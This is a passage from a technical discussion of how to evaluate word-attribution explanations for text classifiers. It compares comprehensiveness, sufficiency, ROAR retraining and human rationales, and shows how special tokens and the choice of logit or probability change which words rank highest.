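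A scores better on comprehensiveness and B on sufficiency, while comparison with the human rationale doesn't favor either. Removing A's words leaves "bad" without its negation, so the original prediction no longer holds. B's words make sense by themselves, but removing them doesn't hurt the prediction because the remaining "superb" is enough for a positive verdict.

Comprehensiveness suits someone who wants to know which words the prediction needs, while sufficiency suits someone who wants a short extract that justifies it. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference.

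### Missing tokens and retrained models

Both measures also rely on texts such as "and bad", which are unlike anything in the training data. Mihaila lists this among the main faults of perturbation tests. When the probability falls after masking a word, the word may have been important, or the gap may have made the model's prediction unreliable. An explainer can then score well by picking words whose absence breaks the sentence, even if they carry little evidence for the class.

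Redundancy can also make a word look unimportant, as it does with leave-one-out scores, because another word supports the same prediction. The results also depend on how testers remove tokens. Deleting a token shifts all later positions, replacing it with a mask token leaves a visible gap, and replacing it with a vector of zeros creates an input that no text produces.

SHAP calculates its scores by masking parts of the text and observing how the output changes, and Eggen and colleagues test explainers in a similar way, by masking tokens. This similarity gives SHAP an advantage over methods based on a single backward pass and partly explains its strong results. The advantage is legitimate if the user wants to know how the model reacts to masking, but it doesn't show that SHAP better describes the model's calculation on the complete text.

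In 2018, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which avoids testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. The tester removes the highest-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. The training texts have the same kind of gaps as the test texts, so a sharp drop in accuracy means that the removed features were informative.

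But the explainer explained the original classifier, not the new model. Suppose the original classifier relied on "superb" and ignored "wonderful". After the tester removes "superb" everywhere, the new model can learn to use "wonderful" and stay just as accurate, which makes a correct explanation look wrong. The new model can also predict the class from the position of the gaps alone if an explainer tends to pick words near the end of positive reviews and near the start of negative ones. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a new training run for every explainer and every amount of removed text. Testing ten explainers at five levels takes 50 runs.

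Human rationales avoid both gaps and retraining, but they are poorly suited to testing explanations of wrong predictions. Arras and colleagues and Mihaila reasonably exclude these predictions, because a model that got the answer wrong probably didn't follow the evidence that people would point to. Yet wrong predictions are often the ones that users most want to understand. An explainer that always highlights emotional words would agree well with annotators on correct predictions but could still fail to show why the classifier called a favourable review negative.

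### Special tokens and the explained score

Rankings can also differ because of choices that many papers hardly mention, such as how to treat special tokens. In the worked example for GAE, [CLS] scored 1.1, more than either word. Arras and colleagues saw a similar effect in their heatmaps for Llama, where ALTI-Logit gave high importance to the beginning-of-text token, while AttnLRP concentrated importance on the subject.

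Suppose an explainer assigns relevance of 0.5 to a special token, 0.3 to the subject and 0.2 to all other words combined. The subject then has 30% of the relevance if the tester counts the special token and 60% if not. Neither choice is obviously right. Leaving the token out makes the explanation easier to read but hides half of the relevance the method assigned.

The choice of which score to explain matters even more. An explainer can start from the logit of one class, the difference between two logits, or a probability. Suppose "film" adds 0.8 to the positive logit and 0.7 to the negative one, while "charming" adds 0.4 to the positive logit and subtracts 0.3 from the negative one. An explanation of the positive logit ranks "film" first, with 0.8 against 0.4 for "charming". An explanation of the difference gives "film" 0.1 and "charming" 0.7. The predicted class depends only on the difference,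 so most readers would expect the second explanation.

With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference $d$ between the logits, and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}=p\,(1-p)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial x}.$$

The Gradient×Input scores for $p$ are the scores for $d$ multiplied by a single factor, so both rank the tokens in the same order. At a probability of 0.99, this factor is about 0.01. Integrated Gradients can rank the tokens differently for $p$ and $d$, because the factor changes along the path from the baseline to the input.

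This affects how to read a perturbation test. If the explainer starts from a single logit but the tester records the probability, the relevance assigned to "film" counts as a mistake, even though it correctly explains that logit. Arras and colleagues avoid the problem by explaining the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. For a sentiment classifier, a user can do the same by starting LRP, GAE or Integrated Gradients from the positive logit minus the negative one.
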